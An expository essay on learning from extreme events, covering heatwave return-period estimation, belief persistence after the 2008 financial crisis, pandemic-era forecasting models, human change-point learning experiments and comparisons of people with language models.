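| Shape ξ | Median year | 1-in-10-year level | 1-in-100-year level | Upper bound | Return period of 39 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 32.5 °C | 34.4 °C | 35.4 °C | 36 °C | Infinite |
| −0.2 | 32.6 °C | 34.9 °C | 36.8 °C | 40 °C | 33,000 years |
| 0 | 32.6 °C | 35.6 °C | 39.4 °C | None | 80 years |

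Ordinary summers hardly distinguish these distributions. A maximum of 32.5 °C is only about 7% more probable with a shape of −0.4 than with −0.2. But a single summer at 39 °C rules out the first row, however many earlier summers favored it. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, finds the parameters that maximize the product of all the observations' probability densities, and one density of zero makes the whole product zero.

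Estimates from short records also tend to make extreme events look too rare. *The Effect of a Short Observational Record* (Zeder, 2023) tested the standard method on climate simulations and artificial data. Fits to short records generally underestimated how high extreme temperatures could go, and therefore overestimated the return periods of rare heatwaves. This bias has grown in recent decades as the climate has warmed.

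### The 2021 heatwave exceeded its fitted upper bound

In late June 2021, temperatures in Oregon, Washington and western Canada broke records by several degrees. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, a Canadian record. The heat caused an estimated 619 excess deaths in British Columbia and about 300 more in Washington and Oregon.

Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, studied an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. They averaged each day's maximum temperature over the area and took the highest value of each year. The record before 2021 was 34.0 °C, and the 2021 value was 39.7 °C. They then fitted generalized extreme value (GEV) distributions whose location parameter rises with global temperature, and treated the 2021 value in three ways.

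| Treatment of 2021 | Fitted shape | Return period of 39.7 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | About −0.4 | Infinite |
| Left out, but the fit must allow 39.7 °C | About −0.2 | At least 10,000 years |
| Included | About −0.2 | About 1,000 years, and at least 100 |

The first fit described the data up to 2020 very well. Its upper bound was 35.5 °C, give or take 1.3 °C, so the heatwave exceeded it by about 4 °C. The second fit described the earlier data noticeably worse. Philip and colleagues found none of the three fits fully satisfying. They used the third, in which the 95% interval for the shape parameter still ran from −0.5 to 0.

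*Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) points out that weather services had forecast the extreme temperatures well several days ahead. The heatwave was therefore a black swan for the statistical fit but not for the forecasts, which started from the state of the atmosphere that week.

Including the 2021 heatwave in the estimate assumes that it came from the same distribution as earlier summers. Philip and colleagues considered two explanations for why it was so extreme. The region may have had very bad luck, or the warming climate may have set off feedbacks that made the heatwave a different kind of event. They assumed the first but said the second needed more research.

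The evidence is mixed. Zhang, Risser and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which adding the 2021 values made the GEV distribution fit significantly worse at many weather stations, as one would expect if the process had changed. They also cite a study of climate simulations in which comparable temperatures occurred only about once in 100,000 years. Lucarini (2023) concluded from long simulations that the 2021 heatwave was an unlikely but possible result of natural variability, and that climate change had made such a heatwave much more probable.

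### More data from nearby stations

Whether to include the event matters less if the earlier data can provide more information about the tail. Zhang, Risser and colleagues fitted four models to temperatures from 438 US stations from 1950 to 2020. They counted the stations where the 2021 temperature exceeded the fitted upper bound.

| Model | Stations above their bound |
|---|---|
| Each station separately, with greenhouse gas levels | Over 38% |
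| Also with drought, urban growth and a Pacific climate cycle | 28% |
| Also with similar parameters for nearby stations | 10.3% |
| Also allowing for heatwaves that hit many stations at once | 3.4% |

A single station may have escaped the worst heat in its region for 70 years by luck, and a model fitted to that station alone treats the absence of such heat as evidence of a physical limit. Pooling information across stations corrects some of this error. Similarly, neural weather models can forecast strong cyclones in one ocean after training on strong cyclones in others.

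The results don't show that anyone could have predicted the risk in 2020, though. The researchers designed the models after the heatwave, when they knew what the models had to explain. The calculation for 2021 also used that summer's average drought conditions, which nobody knew beforehand and which the heatwave itself may have worsened.

The estimated trend also matters, because an event that seems extremely unlikely in a stable climate can be much less surprising in a changing one. The 2026 study *Modeling inter-exceedance times of extreme heat days* examines how long heatwaves lasted in Europe that summer, the warmest on record in the west of the continent. Models without a trend gave return periods above 1,000 years at 29 locations under one definition of a heatwave and 16 under another. When the models allowed the risk to change over time, the counts fell to three and nine.

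A short record can produce a misleading trend. In *On the attribution of weather events to climate change*, Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman (2023) fitted generalized extreme value (GEV) distributions to a simulated climate with no rise in greenhouse gases. Extreme heat in Australia still appeared to depend strongly on global temperature, because natural cycles such as El Niño affected both. For a recent drought in Madagascar, they found that the observations were too few to support a conclusion about climate change.

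### The dispute over selection bias

Researchers studied the summer of 2021 because it was extreme, and choosing it for that reason affects their estimates whether or not they include that summer. World Weather Attribution, a research group that analyzes disasters soon after they occur, used to leave out the event it was studying. If researchers choose a region because its heat was exceptional, that heat is not a random draw from the region's climate, and including it makes such heat look too common. The group later accepted including an event if the way researchers define it doesn't depend on the extreme. Philip and colleagues argued that their case partly met this condition, because they chose the general region for its heat but drew the exact boundaries by population and terrain.

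Leaving the event out also biases the estimate, as Miralles and Davison (2023) explain in *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*. Suppose researchers start a study the first time a temperature exceeds some threshold η. Every earlier value must then be below η, since a higher one would have prompted the study sooner. Using only the earlier values makes extremes look too rare, while adding the final value without correction makes them look too common.

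Their remedy is to change the likelihood, the product that the fitting method maximizes. If f is the probability density and the study starts after year T, the corrected likelihood is

[f(x₁)/F(η)] × … × [f(x_{T−1})/F(η)] × f(x_T)/[1 − F(η)].

Dividing by F(η) accounts for the earlier values having to be below the threshold. Dividing the last term by 1 − F(η) means the fit uses how far the final value exceeded the threshold, but gives no extra weight to the fact that it did.

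For Portland's airport, where the temperature reached 46.7 °C in 2021, the four possible fits gave these results.

| Likelihood | 2021 included | 2021 left out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 736 years (95% interval 147 to 5,744) | Infinite |
| Corrected | 1,830 years (95% interval 183 to 16,987) | Infinite |

The correction more than doubles the estimate, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference has little practical meaning. It matters far more that both estimates are finite. The fits without 2021 give an infinite estimate, so a planner who used them would conclude that heat like that already observed in 2021 can't happen again.

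Miralles and Davison generally recommend leaving the event out if researchers use the standard likelihood. But in cases like Portland, where a negative shape parameter would make the event impossible, they prefer to include it and apply the correction. One weakness of the correction is that researchers usually have to guess the threshold after the event. For Portland, Miralles and Davison assumed that a study would start the first time a summer maximum was at least 4 °C above the 1981–2010 average.

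They also advise against giving a return period for a single event, if possible. In their simulations, the estimate for an event with a true return period of 1,000 years could easily range from 250 to 4,000 years.

How far one event should move the estimate also depends on how many places were under observation. If researchers would have studied an equally rare heatwave in any of S independent regions, a heatwave with a return period of m years in each region occurs in one of them about every m/S years. With 20 such regions, a 1,000-year heatwave should occur in one of them about every 50 years. Nearby places have similar weather, so combining them shortens the return period less. For a 2016 heatwave in India, Miralles and Davison estimated a return period of 51 years at one station and about 36 years for an event at either of two neighboring stations.

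In the same Indian data, the standard estimate of extreme temperatures jumped when the 2016 heatwave entered the record and then fell slowly as milder years followed. The corrected estimate was more stable. A statistician would call the jump a bias, but a similar pattern in people's beliefs could have large economic effects.

### Lasting changes in belief after a financial crisis

US economic output fell sharply after 2008 and was still about 12% below its earlier trend in 2014. Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran (2015), in *The Tail that Wags the Economy*, propose that the crisis permanently changed people's estimates of risk. In their model, people don't know the true distribution of economic shocks. They estimate it from past data, as a statistician would, and update their estimate every year.

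The method is a kernel density estimator, which places a small bell curve on each past observation and averages the curves:

ĝ(x) = (1/n) × [Ω(x − x₁) + … + Ω(x − xₙ)],

where n is the number of observations and Ω is the bell curve. Unlike a single normal distribution, the estimate can have a bump far from the center if something extreme has happened there.

The main shocks in the model are changes in the value of business property and equipment. A shock of 1 means no change, and most years since 1950 were close to that. The shocks in 2008 and 2009 were 0.93 and 0.84, mostly because commercial real estate lost so much value. The estimated probability of a shock below 0.90 was almost zero with data up to 2007 and about 2.5% with data up to 2009.

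The change in a risk estimate after an extreme event lasts because the observations never leave the record. Suppose people have seen two crisis years in 60. Those years carry 2/60 of the weight, or 3.3%. After 30 calm years they still carry 2/90, or 2.2%, and halving the original figure would take 60 calm years in total.

People in this model also don't expect their estimate to fall. If they put the chance of a crisis next year at 1 in 30, a crisis would raise the estimate to 3/61 and a calm year would lower it to 2/61. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

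(1/30) × (3/61) + (29/30) × (2/61) = 1/30.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its current value. The full estimator is only approximately a martingale, because each bell curve puts some probability on values nobody has observed, but Kozlowski and colleagues found the difference tiny.

The calculation assumes that crises will keep occurring at the estimated rate. If they stop, the estimate falls slowly. When Kozlowski and colleagues simulated a future with almost no chance of another crisis, the economic effects over the next 30 years were nearly the same. If people had instead fitted a normal distribution, the effects would have faded faster, because every ordinary year would have changed the estimated variance and therefore the tail.

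In the economic part of the model, higher perceived risk makes borrowing more expensive, so firms invest and hire less. Long-run output falls by 10.6% and the capital stock by 15%. If people know the true odds from the start, the same shocks lead to a burst of investment and a recovery.

Kozlowski and colleagues added 60 hypothetical years to the start of their data, including a crisis as bad as the one in 2008 and 2009 to represent the Great Depression, and the lasting loss of output was only slightly smaller. Giving older years less weight can increase the loss, because the recent crisis then counts for more. When each year counted 2% less than the one after it, the loss rose to about 16%.

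These beliefs may not be accurate. The estimator treats each year as an independent draw, so it counts 2008 and 2009 as two events, although they belonged to the same crisis. Counting them as one would halve the 3.3%. The estimator also ignores reforms, and Kozlowski and colleagues say that the financial system is probably much safer than it was in 2006. A person who counts crises correctly can therefore still overestimate the risk of another by ignoring what has changed since the last one.

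### Where the economic evidence is ambiguous

The model matches the size and persistence of the fall in output fairly well, but other theories also predict a long slump. Some economists blame slower productivity growth, an aging population, or weak demand when interest rates can't fall much below zero. Kozlowski and colleagues respond that slow trends don't explain why output dropped to a lower level right after the crisis. They concede that credit costs, share prices and low interest rates are consistent with their theory but don't distinguish it from others.

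The prices of stock options are more direct evidence. An index based on them rises when protection against a large fall in share prices becomes relatively expensive, and it stayed high for years after the crisis. Internet searches for terms such as "financial crisis" also stayed above their earlier level. But option prices depend on how much investors dislike losses as well as how likely they think losses are, so even these prices can't isolate a change in belief.

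After a small shock, the model predicts almost the same path whether or not people learn from it, so comparisons with milder recessions are little help in testing for lasting belief change. The case for such change in the US data therefore depends heavily on one crisis.

In *Pricing Catastrophe*, Ichev and Spruk (2026) examine a different kind of shock, the attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. They used other advanced economies to estimate how Israel's economy would have developed without the attack. Israel's ten-year borrowing costs rose sharply relative to that estimate and stayed high, and consumer confidence remained low, although an index of near-term economic prospects improved. Ichev and Spruk interpret this as a lasting increase in the perceived risk of disaster. However, persistent effects are good evidence of a change in belief only if the shock was brief, and this attack led to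 a long war with large public spending. Lenders would have charged more for that even if they had not changed their view of rare disasters.

### Economic forecasting after March 2020

Forecasters had the opposite problem during the pandemic, because a few months of data could change their models too much. US unemployment rose from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.8% in April, then fell quickly as businesses reopened. Many forecasters use vector autoregressions, which predict each economic variable from recent values of all the variables. The standard fitting method minimizes squared errors, so a few extreme values can outweigh decades of ordinary ones.

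A model with a single variable shows how this happens. Suppose that monthly growth, measured as a deviation from its average, is predicted as b times the previous month's value. The least-squares estimate of b is

b = (sum of each value × the previous value) / (sum of the squared previous values).

Over 400 ordinary months with a variance of 1 and a true b of 0.5, the two sums are about 200 and 400. Growth then falls to −20 in one month and rebounds to +10 in the next. Ignoring the smaller effects of the neighboring months, this pair adds −200 to the first sum and 400 to the second, so the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0 despite the 400 ordinary months before it.

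The simplest remedy is to drop the extreme months. In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) left them out when estimating how 11 US economic series relate to one another. The model still started each forecast from the latest data. Its forecasts were poor in the second quarter of 2020, but afterward they were about as accurate as the median forecast in a survey of professional forecasters.

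Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020*, kept the pandemic months in the data but assumed that shocks were temporarily larger. Their model multiplies the usual size of the errors by a factor s, which is 1 before March 2020. The model estimates s separately for March, April and May, after which s gradually returns toward 1. Each month's weight is proportional to 1/s². In the example, if s is 10 in the month of the rebound, that pair adds only −2 and 4 to the sums, and the estimate of b is 198/404, or 0.49.

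For estimating b, this is almost the same as dropping the pair. This fits Lenza and Primiceri's finding that dropping the extreme months can be acceptable for estimating relations. They objected to dropping those months when forecasting, because a model fitted only to calm months greatly underestimates how uncertain the next few months are. If s starts at 10 and its excess over 1 shrinks by a fifth each month, s is still about 3.4 after six months, so the forecast range should be more than three times as wide as usual. Schorfheide and Song's good results are consistent with this, because they are for central forecasts, which can be accurate even when the stated range is too narrow.

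Neither approach preserves what the pandemic showed about the tail. Once s returns to 1, another month like April 2020 is again practically impossible in the model, just as it is if the forecaster drops the data. A forecaster may need to discount these months when estimating how the economy normally behaves, but count them fully as evidence that extreme months occur.

*Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that allows for lasting changes in volatility and also gives every month some chance of being an outlier, so forecasters don't need to know in advance when a crisis will begin. The model fitted the pandemic period better than the alternatives tested in the paper. In forecasts for earlier decades, it did at least as well as a conventional model with changing volatility, so allowing for outliers did little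 to worsen forecasts in normal times.

These methods work well when the economy's usual relationships return after the shock. But if a crisis permanently changes how spending responds to unemployment, for example, they have the same weakness as robust losses, and the forecaster has to wait for calmer months to learn the new relationship.

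## How people revise their expectations after a surprise

Economic forecasters in 2020 had to judge whether the pandemic had changed how the economy worked or only disrupted it for a few months. Psychologists study the same problem in experiments where they know the right answer and can measure how much each surprise changes a person's estimate. People often do nearly as well in these experiments as an ideal statistician, sometimes after a single observation. But the experimenters usually tell participants beforehand what kind of surprise to expect, and people do much worse outside the laboratory.

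### Predicting a number whose average jumps

In a widely used task, a person repeatedly predicts the next number on a line from 0 to 300. Each number comes from a normal distribution with a hidden mean, which jumps to a random new position on about one trial in ten. After a large prediction error, the person has to decide whether it was noise or the first sign of a jump.

Jepma, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, analyzed predictions that 30 people made in blocks of 200 trials. The numbers they were trying to predict had a standard deviation of 10 in some blocks and 25 in others. In the cover story, missiles were flying toward Earth, an asteroid layer deflected each one slightly, and the attackers changed their target at unpredictable moments. Participants therefore knew before they started that the numbers would be noisy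 and would sometimes jump.

The task measures a person's learning rate on every trial. Someone who predicts 100, sees 150 and then predicts 110 has moved by 10 after an error of 50, which is a rate of 0.2. Jepma and colleagues found that learning rates rose with the size of the error, especially when low noise made a large error better evidence of a jump. The rates rose immediately after a jump and fell over the following trials.

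### A learning rate that rises with surprise

A simple model captures the main features of this behavior:

new belief = old belief + α × error, with α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ.

Here α is the learning rate and Ω is the probability that a change-point has just occurred. The relative uncertainty, τ, is the share of the uncertainty about the next number that comes from not knowing the mean exactly; the rest comes from noise. If a change-point is certain (Ω = 1), α is 1 and the belief moves all the way to the new number, because the earlier numbers no longer matter. If a change-point is impossible (Ω = 0), α equals τ, which is small once a person has seen many numbers from the same distribution.

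Bayes' rule gives the probability of a jump:

Ω = (H/300) / [H/300 + (1 − H) × N(error)].

H is the chance of a jump on any trial, 1/300 is the probability density of each number after a jump, and N(error) is the height of the normal curve at that distance from the old belief. The table uses a standard deviation of 25, H = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, which is about the value τ has after nine numbers from the same distribution. The last column shows a learner with a fixed learning rate of 0.2.

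| Error | Probability of a jump (Ω) | Learning rate (α) | Change in belief | Change at a fixed rate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 3 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12 | 10 |
| 75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 53 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 99 | 20 |

Doubling the error from 50 to 100 moves the belief more than eight times as far. (The table treats 25 as the full spread of the prediction. Adding the uncertainty about the mean lowers the two learning rates slightly, to 0.22 and 0.97.)

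After the jump, τ rises to about a half, so the next number gets about half the weight, the one after that a third, and the one after that a quarter. This amounts to averaging the numbers seen since the jump and ignoring everything before it.

No fixed learning rate can both adapt quickly after a jump and keep estimates steady in calm periods. After a jump of 100, a learner with a rate of 0.2 needs 11 observations to close 90% of the gap. A learner with a rate of 0.8 closes 96% of it in two, but in calm periods its estimate varies around the true mean with a standard deviation of about 20, compared with 8 for the slower learner. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) illustrates the trade-off with a stock whose average price jumps from $10 to $20. The slow learner undervalues the stock for several days, while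 the fast one overreacts to daily fluctuations.

People probably don't carry out the full Bayesian calculation, which requires tracking every possible time since the last jump. Wilson and colleagues found that a mixture of a few fixed-rate learners, whose weights shift as data come in, matched human predictions better than either the full calculation or a single fixed rate.

The model's quick response depends on H, the probability that the learner assigned to a jump beforehand. With H = 0.1, an error of 100 gives a learning rate of 0.99. With H = 0.001, the same error gives a rate of 0.45, and with H at one in a million, the rate is 0.10, hardly different from the rate after an ordinary number. With H = 0, the learner never infers a change, however large the error, which is the problem Cromwell's rule warns about. The people in these experiments knew that jumps would occur and that any number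 from 0 to 300 was possible, so the jumps surprised them but were hardly black swans.

### The same surprise with opposite meanings

In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019) tested whether people respond to surprise itself or to what it means. Their 39 participants placed a shield on a circle to block shots from a hidden cannon at its center. In change-point blocks, the cannon kept its aim except on about 14% of trials, when it turned to a random new angle. In oddball blocks, the aim drifted slightly from shot to shot, and about 14% of the cannonballs landed at a random place unrelated to the aim.

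A shot landing far from the shield should lead to a large revision in the first setting and almost none in the second. An oddball carries no information about the next shot, so if Ω is the probability of an oddball, the learning rate should be (1 − Ω)τ. With the numbers in the table, an error of 100 would then move the belief by about 0.14 instead of 99.

Participants adjusted in the right direction in both settings, although some adjusted much more than others. Surprise raised their learning rates in change-point blocks and lowered them in oddball blocks. Extreme shots of both kinds produced a larger P300, an electrical brain response that begins about 0.3 seconds after an event. A stronger P300 predicted more learning in change-point blocks and less in oddball blocks. This suggests that the brain registers surprise in much the same way in both settings and interprets it afterward. With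 a gate or a robust loss, by contrast, the engineer decides in advance what effect an extreme reading will have.

But Nassar and colleagues told participants which setting they were in. Before each condition, they explained how the cannon behaved and ran training trials with the cannon visible. Their results show that people can apply a known rule about what surprises mean. Working out which rule applies is harder, because the first number after a jump looks exactly like an oddball. The second number is far more informative. In the number-line example, if the first surprising number is 100 away from the old belief, a second one in the same place is about 30 times more probable in the jump setting than in the oddball setting.

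### When people misjudge the setting

*The Impact of Prior Beliefs about Volatility on Adaptive Behavior* (Bleser, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a high or low tone indicated whether a target would appear on the left or the right. The tone was correct 70% of the time. In half of the 80-trial blocks, the rule linking tones to sides reversed midway. Before each block, the 32 participants read either that the rule would stay the same or that it would change once. Half of these statements were false, and participants knew that some might be.

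When people had to predict the target's location, those who believed that a reversing block was stable had lower learning rates. Expecting a reversal in a stable block made their choices noisier and less accurate. In a version that only required them to react once the target appeared, the statements had no significant effect. People generally adapted to the reversals anyway, so a false belief that nothing will change slows learning without preventing it, at least when the person has some reason to doubt that belief.

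People seem to adjust too little between stable and unstable conditions when they have to infer from data which they are in. In a demand-forecasting experiment with temporary and permanent shocks, forecasters overreacted to their errors in stable conditions and underreacted in unstable ones. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) repeated this experiment and eight others with language models. Across the nine, the models largely reproduced the effects found in people.

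Experiments that ask people for choices instead of numbers have similarly mixed results. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), 37 people chose between two options, one with a 75% chance of reward and the other with a 25% chance, and these chances sometimes switched. They picked the better option on 72% of trials, close to what a near-optimal strategy achieved. They did slightly worse than that strategy just before a switch and slightly better two trials after it, as one would expect if they never became fully confident about which option was currently better.

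*Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* (Kiely, Zhang et al., 2026) studied 120 people across six bandit tasks. In four of the tasks, participants updated almost optimally, relying on new evidence while unsure and on existing beliefs once confident. But in a slot-machine game about avoiding losses, 22 of 53 participants did the reverse and lost points as a result. Losses alone were not the cause, because people did well in another loss-avoidance game that gave no feedback after each choice.

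### Rare events learned from experience

When people learn the odds from experience, they often behave as if rare events mattered less than they do. Experiments by Hertwig and colleagues helped establish this in 2004. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, ran new experiments of this kind with 110 people. In one, people chose between a safe option that always paid 0 and a risky option that paid 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. They chose the risky option 71% of the time, although it lost 0.1 points per trial on average. When the payoffs were reversed, the risky option usually lost 1 point and occasionally gained 10. People then chose it only 28% of the time, although it was now the better option.

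Lack of experience with the rare outcomes can't explain this result. Participants saw what both options would have paid on each of 100 trials, so a typical person saw about ten rare outcomes. In everyday life, people may underweight rare events partly because they have never experienced one. A 1% risk, for example, has a 61% chance of not occurring in 50 tries.

A surprise made people more likely to change their choice, even when that choice had just avoided a loss. After losing 10 points on the risky option, people switched away from it 33% of the time, compared with 22% after an ordinary gain. Among those who had just chosen the safe option, 58% switched to the risky one after seeing that it would have lost 10 points, compared with 48% after seeing that it would have gained 1.

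The influence of a rare event also changed over time, falling to its lowest point three trials afterward and then growing again. Earlier studies had found a peak 12 to 15 trials after the event, as if people thought another one was due. None of this resembles what a single learning rate, fixed or adaptive, would produce.

People tend to give rare events too much weight when someone describes the odds to them, and too little when they learn the odds from experience. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. It helps explain why someone might overpay for insurance against a 1% chance of loss described in a brochure, yet ignore a similar risk that has not yet caused any trouble.

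### Floods, crashes and AI forecasts

The economist Justin Gallagher reported in 2014 that demand for flood insurance in the United States rises after a flood and then fades. Some rise makes sense if people are learning about the risk. But an estimate based on counting past floods falls slowly. Two floods in 60 years give an annual risk of 3.3%, and ten more years without a flood lower it only to 2.9%. If demand falls faster than that, people are forgetting the flood, unless they have learned of something that lowers the risk, such as a new levee.

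Financial crashes seem to have the opposite effect. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found in 2011 that people who lived through poor stock market returns stayed cautious about financial risk long afterward. Lasting caution can be reasonable, as in the model by Kozlowski and colleagues, where a crisis stays in everyone's data permanently. But people of all ages can look up the same history of returns. If their estimates depend on which crashes they lived through, at least some are giving their own experience too much weight.

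These cases are harder to judge than laboratory tasks, because nobody knows the true probability of a flood or a crash. A choice to buy insurance or shares also depends on income and on how much a person dislikes losses, so it is an imperfect measure of belief.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, in September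 2026.

Todd's own mistakes illustrate the change-point problem when a forecaster has no instructions. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to its earlier pace. His forecasts were often halfway between the two. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

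A forecast in the middle is sensible if both trends are equally plausible and the aim is to avoid large errors. But it will be wrong whichever trend continues, so it matters most how quickly the forecaster revises it once the data favor one of them. Todd says he had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterward.

He names a second mistake, misjudging how scores grow, which a higher learning rate would not have fixed. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

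Todd's comparison mostly measures prediction, because most of the forecasts predated the outcomes and the forecasters could not revise them. One unexpected acceleration can also make many forecasts too low at once, so the misses are related. The misses are better evidence that people failed to foresee the acceleration than that they failed to learn from it.

### People and language models on the same tasks

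In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave people and language models the same reversal task. On each trial, the participant saw one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", and answered "left" or "right". A correct answer earned $5 or $25 in the game. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct answers for all four words reversed without warning.

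This design separates two ways of learning. After a reversal, someone who memorizes an answer for each word has to relearn all four, while someone who has understood the structure can infer from one mistake that everything has reversed and answer correctly the next time a different word appears. Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if accuracy on that different word was significantly above chance across the reversals.

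People passed this test more often than models did. The 11 open models, which had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, passed in only 16% of sessions, though larger models passed more often. On average, the open models answered the first new word correctly 45% of the time, so they still followed the old rule slightly more often than the new one. Commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally did better than the open models but worse than people. In the sessions that passed, accuracy recovered after one error to more than 90% for people and about 80% for models.

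Parts of the method probably made the gap look larger than it is. The main analysis excluded 17 of the 58 human sessions because their overall accuracy was below 80%, while the models only had to show that they had learned the rule before each reversal. A session also needs nine correct answers across ten reversals to pass, so a participant who is right 80% of the time would pass only about 38% of sessions. A modest difference in accuracy can become a large difference in pass rates. The commercial models together contributed only 27 sessions.

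The open models did much better after further training on sequences from similar games with different words, passing 76% of their sessions. So the original models had failed more because they didn't tend to look for a hidden switch than because they couldn't represent one. Human participants either already had that tendency or picked it up during the session.

Horowitz and Plonsky also gave their gambling tasks to two small commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. On average, the models' choices resembled people's. People chose the risky option with the rare loss 71% of the time, and the models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how the prompt presented past trials.

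The sequence of choices was very different, though. Immediately after a loss of 10 points, the models almost abandoned the risky option, but one trial later they had returned to it as if nothing had happened. Across all four gambling tasks, a rule that picks whichever option paid more on the last trial matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices and 67% of people's. The models reacted strongly to the surprise but made almost no lasting use of it, even though the full history was available to them throughout.

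A model can predict people's choices well without being able to adapt as they do. Centaur is a language model trained on people's decisions in psychology experiments. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes 32 runs in which Centaur played a game with two options, and the rewards reversed once. On average, it shifted only weakly away from the option that had stopped giving rewards, and in some runs it didn't shift at all. The paper also shows that a rule that just repeats earlier choices can predict human decisions in this task reasonably well.

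Models do better than people at some tasks. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compares the two on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which players must discover a hidden rule for matching cards, and the rule changes without notice after enough correct matches. All the models except DeepSeek found the first rule in fewer rounds than people did, but this doesn't mean they would also be quicker to abandon it when the rule changed.

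People also have no clear advantage over learned models in forecasting a series of numbers. In one common experiment, each value equals ρ times the previous one plus noise. If ρ is 0, an extreme value doesn't help predict the next, so every extreme is a one-off, or oddball. If ρ is 1, every change lasts. People overreact to recent values in this experiment, most strongly when ρ is low.

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found the same pattern in a language model. When ρ was 0 and the model raised its forecast by 10, the outcome fell short of the new forecast by 4.6 on average. When ρ was 1, it fell short by 2.6. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided most of this bias in short-term forecasts, while smaller models made the same mistake as people. In longer-term forecasts, the larger models showed the bias too.

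### How far people update better

People's clearest advantage is noticing that a hidden rule has changed and applying the change to cases they haven't seen yet. In the reversal task, they did this after only one error. They also use more of their past experience than the small models did in the gambling tasks. Their advantage is much weaker when a surprise is temporary and nobody tells them so, because they tend to overreact, as they did in the forecasting experiments.

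Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, and several were small even by the standards of the time. The newest models might do much better on the same tasks, especially since larger models did better on both the reversal task and short-term forecasting.

Humans have nearly lost their lead over AI in forecasting real-world questions. In the tournament Ben Wilson (2026) describes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The tournament measures general forecasting skill, so it doesn't show how people or bots revise their expectations after a shock.

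None of these experiments confronted people and models with an event that both had considered impossible. The laboratory tasks come closest when the instructions are wrong, as in the blocks that Bleser and colleagues falsely described as stable. People learned more slowly in those blocks but still adapted. However, they had been warned that the instructions might be false, unlike a bank that is certain house prices can't fall everywhere at once.

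## Retraining neural networks after a shock

Most neural networks learn nothing from the events they encounter in use. Engineers train the weights and freeze them before release, so the network treats the same inputs in the same way on the first day of a crisis and on the hundredth. A language model can take in news through its prompt, but its weights don't change. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues observe in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that continuing to train a network on new data usually has too large or too small an effect. The most common strategy is therefore to discard the old network and train another from scratch on both the old and new data, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

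Continued training repeats a short cycle. The network makes predictions for a batch of examples, and a loss function measures the errors. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the average loss. An optimizer moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

### One example in a million

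The effect of an extreme outcome can be both too large and too small, as in a model that has a single weight, c, and predicts c for everything. Suppose its training data contain a million outcomes, of which one is 100 and the others average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With squared error, the best value of c is the average, 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001. The extreme outcome accounts for about 1% of the total loss at c = 0, but it changes the trained model's prediction by only 0.0001.

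The same outcome dominates the step in which it appears. For a batch of B examples, the gradient is

(2/B) × [(c − y₁) + … + (c − y_B)].

With c = 0 and a batch of 100, the extreme outcome contributes −2. The other 99 together typically contribute about 0.2 in either direction, because their errors mostly cancel. At a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction jumps by 0.2, ten times the usual amount. Each later step removes a fifth of what remains, so after ten steps the jump is down to about 0.02, the size of an ordinary fluctuation. The extreme outcome won't come up again for about 10,000 steps.

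Larger batches reduce the effect of an extreme outcome. In a batch of 10,000, the extreme outcome contributes about 0.02, and all the others together contribute about the same. A real network has many weights, and an unusual input may depend on some that ordinary inputs rarely use, so later batches may not undo the whole change.

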